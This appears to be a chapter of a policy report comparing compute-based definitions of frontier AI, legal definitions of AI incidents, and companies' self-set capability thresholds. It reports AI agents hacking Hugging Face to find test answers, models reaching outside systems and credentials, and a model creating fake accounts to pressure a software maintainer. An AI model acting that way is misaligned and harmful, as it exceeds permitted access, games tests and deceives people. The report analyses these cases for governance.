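The EU treats the operation count as evidence of a capability, so a provider can argue that its model is an exception. In California, any foundation model with a high enough count is a frontier model, regardless of its capabilities. A developer that used 10^26 operations to train a mediocre chatbot would therefore be a frontier developer, while one that trained an excellent model with half as many would not.

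California also kept the Stanford group's idea of breadth, which Anderljung and colleagues had thought was probably too vague for a regulatory definition. The vagueness may not matter much yet, because hardly anyone would use 10^26 operations to train a narrow model.

### The arithmetic

Researchers estimate the operations needed to train a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

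A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

Suppose three developers each train a model on 15 trillion tokens:

| Parameters | Operations | Above the EU line (10^25)? | Above the California and New York line (10^26)? |
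|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 2 trillion | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

With this much data, a model crosses the EU line at about 111 billion parameters and the American one at about 1.1 trillion.

The smallest model in the table is close enough to the EU line that later training could push it over. If its developer uses another 2 × 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^25 and the model is presumed to pose systemic risk. It would stay below the line if the law counted only the original training run.

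A model's design also affects whether it crosses the thresholds. Many large models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters enter the formula. A sparse model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 100 billion at a time needs about 9 × 10^24 operations. It would fall below both thresholds, but an ordinary model of the same size would exceed them.

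### Why legislatures count operations

In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 operations as an example of a possible threshold, but said they had no definite recommendation. They argued that a compute threshold is simple and objective, and that developers can tell in advance whether they will cross it. It also tends to spare developers who can't afford to comply. They estimated that 10^26 operations would cost nearly $100 million or more at 2023 prices. $100 million is also the figure that SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act later used for training costs.

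The EU's reasoning was similar. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AI Act's recitals assume that providers know before training ends whether they will exceed the compute threshold, because training takes a lot of planning. A test of dangerous abilities would also invite disputes about its fairness, whereas two engineers with the same training records should arrive at roughly the same compute count.

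The fullest comparison of the alternatives is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047. The group considered thresholds based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of training, the model's test results, and the model's impact (such as its number of users), and recommended choosing whichever fits the purpose of the rule. For example, a law against misuse could base its threshold on a model's performance at cyberattacks, and a law about society's dependence on AI could use the number of users.

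They then added the three practical considerations that SB 53 later gave the Department of Technology: timing, simplicity and verification by outsiders. Computing power does well on the first two but less well on the third, because outsiders need help from whoever runs the data centre. The group cited an earlier New York policy to show why outside verification matters, since many companies may decide that a law doesn't cover them if they are left to judge for themselves.

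SB 53 follows the report only in part. Bommasani and Singer's group advised against using training compute alone and thought it might work best as an easy first filter to identify developers who deserve a closer look. They also cautioned against using general measures of company size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models. California combined a compute threshold with a revenue threshold, so a small company with a very powerful model needs no safety framework, though it must still publish a transparency report.

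The vocabulary reached California partly through people who had worked on the earlier papers. Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang, Fei-Fei Li and Daniel Ho worked on both the 2021 Stanford paper and the California report. Markus Anderljung, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on frontier AI, reviewed the California draft.

### Where the count goes wrong

The California report also shows how the proxy fails. It lists Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters, among the frontier models of March 2025. By the formula above, a developer would have to train a model of that size on about 520 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, some 35 times as many as in the examples. QwQ-32B is therefore almost certainly not a frontier model under California's law, although the state's expert group called it one.

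Small models can do this well partly because of reinforcement learning, which Alibaba used to improve QwQ-32B. Brundage and colleagues call the early focus on pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, a good example of how a proxy can go wrong. The EU, California and New York all count reinforcement learning, so they avoid the crudest version of this mistake. But their laws count every operation equally, even though one used for reinforcement learning may improve a model more than one used for pre-training.

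Counting later training also weakens the main argument for the proxy, which is that developers know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. A model can cross it months after its first training run. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw that one company could publish the parameters of a model just below the threshold and another could then train it past that point. They suggested minimal requirements for anyone who openly releases a model within a factor of ten or a hundred of the threshold.

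Distillation is another way to stay below the compute threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher" and gets much of the teacher's ability with far fewer operations. The EU counts the operations used to generate such synthetic data, but these are few compared with those used to train the teacher. New York's original bill covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. New York dropped that clause when it adopted California's definition, which gave the two states a uniform definition but removed the only provision aimed at this problem.

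The EU and New York, like California, do not count the computing power that a model uses to answer questions. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations to write each token. If its developer lets it write 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, instead of 1,000, each answer takes 100 times as much computing power and may be much better, but the model's training count stays at 9 × 10^24 operations.

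These failures all let capable models escape, but the proxy can also catch models that are far behind the leaders, because cheaper chips let ordinary developers reach the threshold. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities moves with the most advanced models, while the 10^25 threshold is fixed. The 400-billion-parameter model in the table might have matched the best in the world in 2023. It would not today, but the act would still presume that it does.

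Compute is therefore a reasonable first filter but a poor definition. The EU's version is better designed than California's because officials can add a model that falls below the compute threshold, and a provider can contest the inclusion of one above it. Both options require the Commission to have enough technical staff to judge a model's abilities, a difficulty the threshold was supposed to avoid.

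### Attempts to move the line

The AI Act allows for its computing threshold to become outdated. A recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls it an "initial threshold" and says that benchmarks should supplement it. Article 51 instructs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. Better algorithms would justify lowering the threshold, because they produce the same ability with fewer operations, while more efficient hardware would justify raising it, because cheaper computing brings more unremarkable models above it.

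France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. France is home to Mistral, one of Europe's few developers of large models. Both governments had an interest in the outcome, but they could still be right that the threshold is becoming outdated.

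LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note in February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months. The EU amended the AI Act that summer, but the official text of 27 July still has 10^25 in Article 51, and that threshold applied when enforcement began six days later.

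In California, only the Legislature can change the threshold. New York gave its regulators direct power to make rules, according to Gluck, but that power may not extend to the threshold. If either state changes its threshold alone, the definitions that Hochul's amendments aligned will diverge again.

Anderljung and colleagues had proposed that, to avoid this kind of delay, a law could lower its threshold automatically, using a formula tied to new models' benchmark results, much as some American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. None of the laws in the table includes such a formula. It would account only for improvements in algorithms, and it would bring more models under the EU's rules at a time when member states want fewer covered.

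### Other meanings in use

Outside the law, people still use "frontier" without a numerical threshold. Bengio and colleagues write about risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities", using the word loosely for the most capable general-purpose AI. They also use "systemic risks" differently from the EU. They mean risks that arise as AI spreads through society, such as job losses or a decline in critical thinking, while in the AI Act the term refers to risks that stem from the high-impact capabilities of particular models. Bengio and colleagues note this difference, but a reader who sees the phrase alone could easily confuse the two meanings.

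*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published by the World Internet Conference in November 2026, gives the broadest recent definition. The conference is a China-based international organisation, and contributors to the report included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as universities in several countries. The definition covers models at the frontier "in general-purpose or specialized domains", along with the agents, multi-agent systems and robots built on them. It sets no threshold for parameters or compute, and whether a system qualifies can depend on its tools and permissions.

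If a logistics company buys access to a leading model and uses it to control warehouse robots, the robots are frontier AI under the conference's definition, but the company is not a frontier developer under California's law because it has not trained a model. The conference's definition is a better guide to where harm might occur, since a model that can move heavy machinery poses dangers that the same model in a chat window does not. But it would be very hard to enforce, because a change of permissions could turn an ordinary system into a frontier one overnight.

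When the California group published its draft report in March 2025, it received more than 60 responses, mostly from academics, businesses and non-profit organisations. Bommasani and colleagues report that the comments on definitions mainly showed confusion about closely related terms such as "frontier AI", "foundation models" and "artificial general intelligence", though some respondents liked the fine distinctions. Their summary doesn't specify how many people were confused or by what exactly. But the respondents had all chosen to comment on a technical policy report, so the terms are probably at least as confusing to everyone else.

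## Five definitions of an AI incident

A law that singles out the most powerful AI developers must also specify which events they have to report. Some definitions of "incident" require actual harm, while others include near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and notes that the OECD still described "AI incident" as an emerging term in 2024.

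### The five texts

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about AI failures. It defines an incident as any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system "is implicated". Because the harm only has to be alleged, the editors can list an event before anyone has established what caused it. Anyone can submit a report, and a leaderboard of contributors encourages people to send more.

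The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also takes submissions from the public. It defines an incident as a "sudden" event, such as a loss or a disruption, that "becomes public" and causes or could cause harm. This includes near misses but excludes failures that a company keeps secret. Read strictly, "sudden" also excludes slow damage, such as a hiring tool rejecting qualified women for years.

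The OECD defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and it doesn't have to be serious. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Under the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, each jurisdiction can decide which incidents and hazards to address.

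The EU's AI Act defines only a "serious incident". Its list of harms is similar to the OECD's, but most of them must be severe: a death, serious harm to someone's health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property or the environment. Breaching EU laws that protect fundamental rights also counts, but near misses do not.

California's SB 53 has the narrowest definition. It recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

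1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
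4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Only the fourth kind can occur without harming anyone. New York planned to tie its definition to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but adopted California's text instead.

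| Definition | Harm required | Near misses | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Any, and it may be only alleged | Included | Nobody | None |
| AIAAIC | Any, actual or potential, in a public event | Included | Nobody | None |
| OECD | Any within its list | Separate term, "hazard" | Nobody | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mostly death or serious harm | Excluded | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 |
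| California, SB 53 | Death, bodily injury or catastrophe, except for some deception | Some deception only | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Frontier developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

### A hack during a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from hacking, and the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and shut the intrusion down before OpenAI had traced it to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. When OpenAI announced the intrusion, it was unclear whether the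 agents had taken customer or partner data.

The hack easily meets the AI Incident Database's definition, since it was at least a near harm. It became an incident under AIAAIC's definition on 16 July, when Hugging Face made it public. It is probably also an incident under the OECD's definition, because the attack imposed costs on Hugging Face and the OECD doesn't require harm to property to be serious. Someone who doubts that these costs are "harm to property" could call the hack a hazard rather than an incident.

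The EU's definition depends on the word "serious". Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited, so the hack probably doesn't qualify as serious harm to property. It might qualify if the agents exposed personal data, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. Even then, Article 73 would not require OpenAI to report, since its test agents were not a high-risk system on the EU market. The act separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice for those providers also lists serious cybersecurity breaches and gives providers five days to report them. OpenAI has signed the code, which may well cover the hack even if the act's definition does not.

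The hack doesn't fit California's first three categories because it injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena examine three conditions for the fourth. The first is that the model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". OpenAI's agents bypassed the company's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But they may simply have used every means available, and public accounts don't show whether they tried to hide what they were doing.

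The law has an exception for evaluations, and KQED wrote that it "expressly excludes" the kind OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the text supports them. It covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking within a controlled environment. The exception would apply if a developer gave a model a chance to disable its monitoring to see whether it would lie about doing so, but not if the model did the same thing unprompted during an ordinary coding test.

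The last condition is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to meet, because a hack with limited costs and no injuries is far from mass casualties. But SB 53's list of ways a model could cause a catastrophe includes carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both on a small scale, so there is a reasonable argument that the hack met the condition. The state official who told legislators that the hack fell below the threshold evidently disagreed.

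Other cases from the same summer fit the clause even less well. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's announcement and found that three of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue because of a misconfiguration. The models were acting on this false information, so it is hard to argue that they were deceiving Anthropic.

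*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, internet access in its own test. The institute later reported that the model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. This was plainly deceptive, but California's fourth category covers only deception "against the frontier developer", and the model deceived someone outside Anthropic.

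### A death linked to a chatbot

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that offers AI companions. His mother sued the company and Google, alleging that the chatbot had contributed to his death. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the allegation was true. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act applied at the time, but one can still ask how their definitions would treat a similar death today.

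The AI Incident Database can include such a death because its definition requires only an "alleged" harm in which an AI system "is implicated". AIAAIC's definition also covers it because, although the conversations went on for months, the death was sudden and the lawsuit made it public. The OECD's definition is stricter because it requires that the use of the system led to the death, at least "indirectly". People who disagree about what caused the death will disagree about whether it was an incident under it.

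The EU's definition raises the same question of cause. In draft guidance published in September 2025, the European Commission took a fairly broad view of indirect harm. One example is a doctor who misdiagnoses a patient because an AI system misread a scan. A chatbot that encouraged a user to harm himself could similarly be an indirect cause. However, Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, and companion chatbots are not generally on the EU's list. The death could therefore be a serious incident that nobody has to report under that article. If the chatbot ran on a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the model's provider might have to report it under the separate duty.

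SB 53 almost certainly doesn't cover the death. One death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The third category requires only one death, but it must result from "loss of control", which SB 53 doesn't define, and a chatbot that keeps up an intimate conversation with a teenager may be working much as its developer intended. The model would also have to be a frontier model.

Another California law, SB 243, covers such chatbots and requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That figure will measure how often the safeguard operated rather than how many users died.

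| Definition | Hugging Face hack | Chatbot death | Words that decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Yes | "near harm"; "alleged" |
| AIAAIC | Yes, once public | Yes, once public | "becomes public" |
| OECD | Probably; otherwise a hazard | Yes, if the chatbot contributed | "harm to property"; "indirectly leads to" |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | Yes, if the chatbot contributed, but Article 73 probably requires no report | "serious"; "indirectly leads to" |
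| California and New York | Arguably not | Almost certainly not | "materially increased catastrophic risk"; "loss of control" |

### How the OECD wrote its definition

In *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition*, the OECD first surveyed how AI researchers and other fields use the term. The working group behind the 2024 definitions included Kevin Paeth and Sean McGregor, who had both helped develop the AI Incident Database, according to UL Research Institutes' *Digital Safety Research Institute Helps Define AI Safety Terminology*. McGregor welcomed the result as a "consensus definition".

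There was less consensus than that suggests. The OECD moved near misses from "incident" to "hazard", while the database still counts them as incidents. Sidhu and colleagues also point to a 2025 proposal by Dixon and Frase for mandatory reporting, which builds on the OECD's definition but also counts near misses as AI incidents. Paeth and McGregor may have influenced other parts of the OECD's text, but the OECD did not adopt their database's approach to near misses.

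The wording appears to come more from the EU. The OECD lists its four groups of harms in the same order as the AI Act and in very similar language. It published the definition in May 2024, before the act became law, so it could only have worked from drafts. Its phrase "management and operation" of critical infrastructure also matches the Commission's 2021 proposal, whereas the final act has "management or operation". The OECD removed the word "serious", added labour and intellectual property rights, and included harm to communities.

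The 2021 proposal also covered incidents that "might have led" to serious harm. EU legislators later removed that phrase, so the definition no longer covered near misses. If they had kept the phrase, a company in OpenAI's position would have found it much harder to argue that a hack with limited damage was not a serious incident.

### How California narrowed its clause

SB 53 changed more in a single summer. The July 2025 text, in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), treated any unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident. The committee then had the bill's author add a duty to report when a model first crossed one of the developer's own capability thresholds. By 21 August the bill listed such a crossing as a fifth category of incident, but that category was gone by 5 September.

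| Event | July and August 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights, or their theft | Always reportable | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or damage to property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deceiving the developer | Reportable outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
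| Crossing a capability threshold for the first time | Reportable in the August text | Not reportable |

These changes probably decided the Hugging Face case. Under the July text, OpenAI might have had to report a loss of control that caused any amount of property damage. It could also have faced a claim of deception that didn't have to meet the condition about catastrophic risk. The changes make little difference to the chatbot case, because the older text also depended on "loss of control". They matter a great deal for espionage, because a foreign government could now copy a frontier model's weights without creating a reportable incident, provided nobody was hurt.

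Legislators also folded a separate term, "dangerous capability", into "catastrophic risk". In July, a dangerous capability included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". In the final text, the model itself must carry out the attack with no meaningful human oversight. A model that helped a human hacker shut down a power grid would have met the July wording but probably not the final one.

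In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not specify which opponents had asked for which change, but letters from industry groups show some of these requests. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained that "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "dangerous capability" overlapped, and asked legislators to unify them. They also objected to wording that allowed the harm to arise from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident. The final text drops both "dangerous capability" and "scheme, or course of conduct".

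The coalition got only some of the exclusions it asked for. The final text exempts publicly available information and harm to which the model did not materially contribute, but it still covers extortion, theft and some cyberattacks, which the coalition had also wanted to exclude.

The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected more directly to the incident clause. Its letter of 21 August, *Senate Bill 53* (2025), warned that companies would have to report trivial events, such as an employee briefly gaining access to a model's weights through a clerical error and changing nothing. About two weeks later, the clause had changed to require death or bodily injury.

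The timing suggests a connection, but the letter contains no request for that condition, which goes much further than needed to address the example. Legislators could have exempted accidental access by staff and still required companies to report theft. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, had argued in July that companies should not face liability for what a model "might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". That argument is closer to a requirement of actual harm, but the group was criticising the definition of catastrophic risk. The letters show that industry groups asked for a narrower law and a single set of terms, but not who proposed counting the theft of weights only when someone is hurt.

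### Whether the differences cause the trouble

Sidhu and colleagues argue that inconsistent definitions cause "genuine friction" between jurisdictions because a definition fixes people's obligations. They are less concerned about inconsistent taxonomies, the schemes that sort incidents into categories. A database can use one taxonomy to classify the causes of incidents and another to classify the harms. The AI Incident Database already hosts several, although nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection.

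The two events partly support this. A researcher could file the chatbot death under "harm to physical health" in one scheme and under a suspected technical failure in another without changing anyone's duties. But OpenAI can face a penalty for not reporting the hack only if it is a "critical safety incident".

California, New York and Illinois have identical definitions, and all three arguably miss the Hugging Face hack, so inconsistency wasn't the problem in that case. If the rest of the world adopted their definition, compliance would be simpler for companies, but the public would get less information. Even where definitions differ, a company can usually comply with all of them by reporting whenever any one applies, so the differences mostly add cost, at least as long as the laws set minimum duties.

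Taxonomies are also harder to distinguish from definitions once they appear in a law. Article 73 gives a provider ten days to report a death but only two to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a faulty AI system shut down a hospital's power supply and a patient died, the choice of category would determine the deadline. California's four kinds of incident form a small taxonomy, and an event that fits none of them isn't reportable.

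Sidhu and colleagues also ask when one incident ends and the next begins. Anthropic found six test runs in which its models had entered outside systems. It counted them as three incidents because four of the runs affected the same organisation, but it could have counted each run separately. The count matters more in California, where deaths only amount to a catastrophe if they arise from a "single incident". If a chatbot contributed to the deaths of 60 users in separate conversations over a year, a lawyer could argue that these were 60 incidents, each far too small to qualify.

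### What companies have reported so far

California has not yet published any figures on critical safety incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must start sending annual summaries to the Legislature and the governor on 1 January 2027. The summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, and the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell whether any company has filed a report.

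The reporting rules had little to do with the disclosures of summer 2026. OpenAI chose to announce its role in the Hugging Face hack, and that announcement led Anthropic to begin its own review. But voluntary disclosure has gaps. Mission Local noted in September that Reuters had linked OpenAI to an earlier incident, from May, that had not been public. OpenAI may have stayed silent partly because of the definition, or for other reasons.

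A company also has to notice an incident before it can report it. The earliest of Anthropic's cases dated from April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July. Two of the three affected organisations told Anthropic they hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it never starts for a company that never checks its test records. The Business Software Alliance had complained that "discovery" could mean suspecting, believing or confirming that an incident had occurred. New York's law is clearer. According to Gluck, its 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so.

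After the hack, a spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 was "designed to be updated". But the annual review covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not that of "critical safety incident".

OpenAI proposed its own extension in August. The Next Web reported that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The word "could" would extend the law to near misses. The clause would cover the Hugging Face hack and probably Anthropic's most serious case, and it fits OpenAI's own recent embarrassment fairly closely. It would not cover outsiders stealing model weights, or a model deceiving its developer without attacking anyone else.

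Arnold and Llerena would go further and require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. They argue that a regulator often needs a report to find out whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous, so these findings shouldn't be conditions for reporting. The industry's worry about too many reports is partly justified, because a company facing a penalty of up to $1 million will tend to report anything doubtful. But a Californian report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. With so little to fill in, a few unnecessary reports seem better than a definition that leaves out stolen weights.

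## Capability thresholds written by the companies they bind

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which a developer promises, or is legally required, to apply stronger safeguards. The law lets each company set its own thresholds.

### How a safety framework works

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the safety policies of 12 companies, including Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, and finds that they have a similar structure. A company names an ability that could cause severe harm, tests its models for it, and promises safeguards for any model that has it. Some safeguards keep thieves from copying the model's weights, and others keep users from getting dangerous help. The policies also describe when the company would halt a release.

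One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises what it calls ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block dangerous answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft.

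The policy doesn't specify a test score for crossing the threshold. Anthropic used to name its tests in advance, but in 2024 it replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold. Anthropic reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or flag a model too early. The threshold is therefore defined conceptually, and Anthropic decides each time what evidence is good enough.

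### One test result under three frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set a threshold for models that could help people create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI's April 2025 framework classes a model as "High" if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat of this kind, compared with the tools available in 2021. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, a model reaches the threshold if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, judged against a set of reference scenarios.

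Suppose a company recruits 80 people with undergraduate science degrees and asks them to plan how to produce a known pathogen. All of them can use a search engine, and half can also use the model. Experts judge 12 of the 40 plans from people with the model workable (30%), compared with 2 of the 40 from people without it (5%).

| Company | What the model must do | How the result would probably count | What the company promises |
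|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds | Over the threshold for known weapons | ASL-3 protections |
| OpenAI | Give novices meaningful extra help to create a known threat | "High" | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| Google DeepMind | Add expected harm on a severe scale | Unclear without an estimate of the harm | A review of the safety case before release |

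Google DeepMind's wording requires an extra calculation. If four groups a year tried to use the model this way, and one workable plan in a hundred led to an attack that killed 10,000 people, the extra 25 percentage points would add 100 expected deaths a year (4 × 0.25 × 0.01 × 10,000). But nobody knows how many groups would try or how many plans would succeed, and a company that halved both guesses would get 25 deaths.

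This approach is closer to what people care about, since a written plan does no harm by itself. Anthropic's and OpenAI's wording is easier to apply to a trial like this one, but both still depend on a vague word: "significantly" for Anthropic and "meaningful" for OpenAI.

The Frontier Model Forum, which all three companies helped found directly or through a parent company, has tried to make such comparisons easier. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) classifies the biological safety tests that developers run. It gives companies common names for these tests but doesn't set a result at which every company must act.

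### How Anthropic rewrote its weapons threshold

Anthropic has a higher threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, applied this threshold to models that could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. The weapons had to be capable of damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

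Later that month, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had tested the model against this threshold in three ways. Experts probed it for dangerous help and compared it with human specialists. People with biology doctorates used it to plan catastrophic scenarios, and experts judged whether the plans would work. Anthropic also compared the model's skill at modelling and designing biological sequences with that of leading professionals.

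Every plan in the trial had critical flaws, while experts could consistently write largely feasible ones. The sequence tests were more worrying, because Mythos Preview was the first model to nearly match the leading experts. Anthropic concluded that the model was still below the threshold, mainly because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and at telling good ideas from bad ones.

The wording of the threshold didn't fit this conclusion well. Anthropic acknowledged that "under a very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such teams significant help, because they made people more productive in general. A model that summarises papers and fixes code will help almost any scientist, including a malicious one. Anthropic argued that its policy was not about this risk, and wrote that it would probably revise the text.

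It did so in version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May. Two days later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 compared the two versions.

| | Version 3.1, April | Version 3.3, May |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | "significantly help" | "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Who receives it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | For example, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
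| What they can do | Create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Carry out the whole process, which would otherwise take one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Point of comparison | None given | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Potential damage | "far beyond" COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic called the change "a clarification of the intent" of the old threshold. It also believed that the arguments it had used to place earlier models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one.

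Some evidence supports this account. Anthropic had already tested whether Mythos Preview could match a top research team or specialised laboratory. The company noted that this test resembled a still earlier version of its policy, which described a team of entry-level PhD biologists approximating a state-backed weapons programme. It therefore applied a demanding standard before it put one back into the text. The new wording is also stricter about damage, since it covers weapons on the scale of COVID-19, while the old wording required something far worse.

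But the new wording is looser on the point that had caused the trouble. Suppose a model halves the time a hostile team takes to design a weapon, but the team still needs a leading specialist to succeed. The model has significantly helped the team, so it could meet the April threshold if the weapon were destructive enough. It would not meet the May threshold, because it hasn't replaced the specialist.

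*Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) recounts the revision and quotes the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit: "A safety floor that each lab can move on its own isn't a floor." This criticism holds even if the new text is better, because CeSIA objects to the company's power to make the change alone. CeSIA was already campaigning for international limits, and helped to organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025.

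### What the rewrite changed in practice

The new wording probably mattered more for the next model than for Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was also below the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

The field calls this kind of help "uplift", so what Anthropic described came very close to the April threshold. Anthropic could still have argued that the weapons in question would not be far worse than COVID-19. If it had published its conclusion under both versions of the threshold, readers could have seen whether the rewrite changed that conclusion.

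According to Anthropic, a later model, Mythos 5.1, also stayed below the threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examined the public evidence and noted how much the decision depended on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The reviewers knew of no automated test that Anthropic had added for this threshold since May. Outsiders can't easily repeat a trial that needs experts in biological weapons and a model without its safeguards.

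Yet Anthropic had fairly little to lose by admitting that a model had crossed the threshold. In its policy, it promises to give such a model protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3, apply them to more kinds of use, and work to identify the most worrying threats and advise policymakers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also lists ASL-3 as Anthropic's promised minimum at both weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Mythos Preview already had protections of about that strength because of the threshold for known weapons.

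Anthropic calls for security against much better-equipped attackers only in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow if other developers don't. Under its 2025 policy, a comparable weapons threshold would have required safeguards beyond ASL-3. Anthropic dropped that approach when it rewrote the entire policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

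The February change may therefore have weakened the threshold more than the May one did. Anthropic is also less likely to have rewritten the wording to escape an expensive duty, because the most expensive one was already gone.

### A threshold met on a forecast

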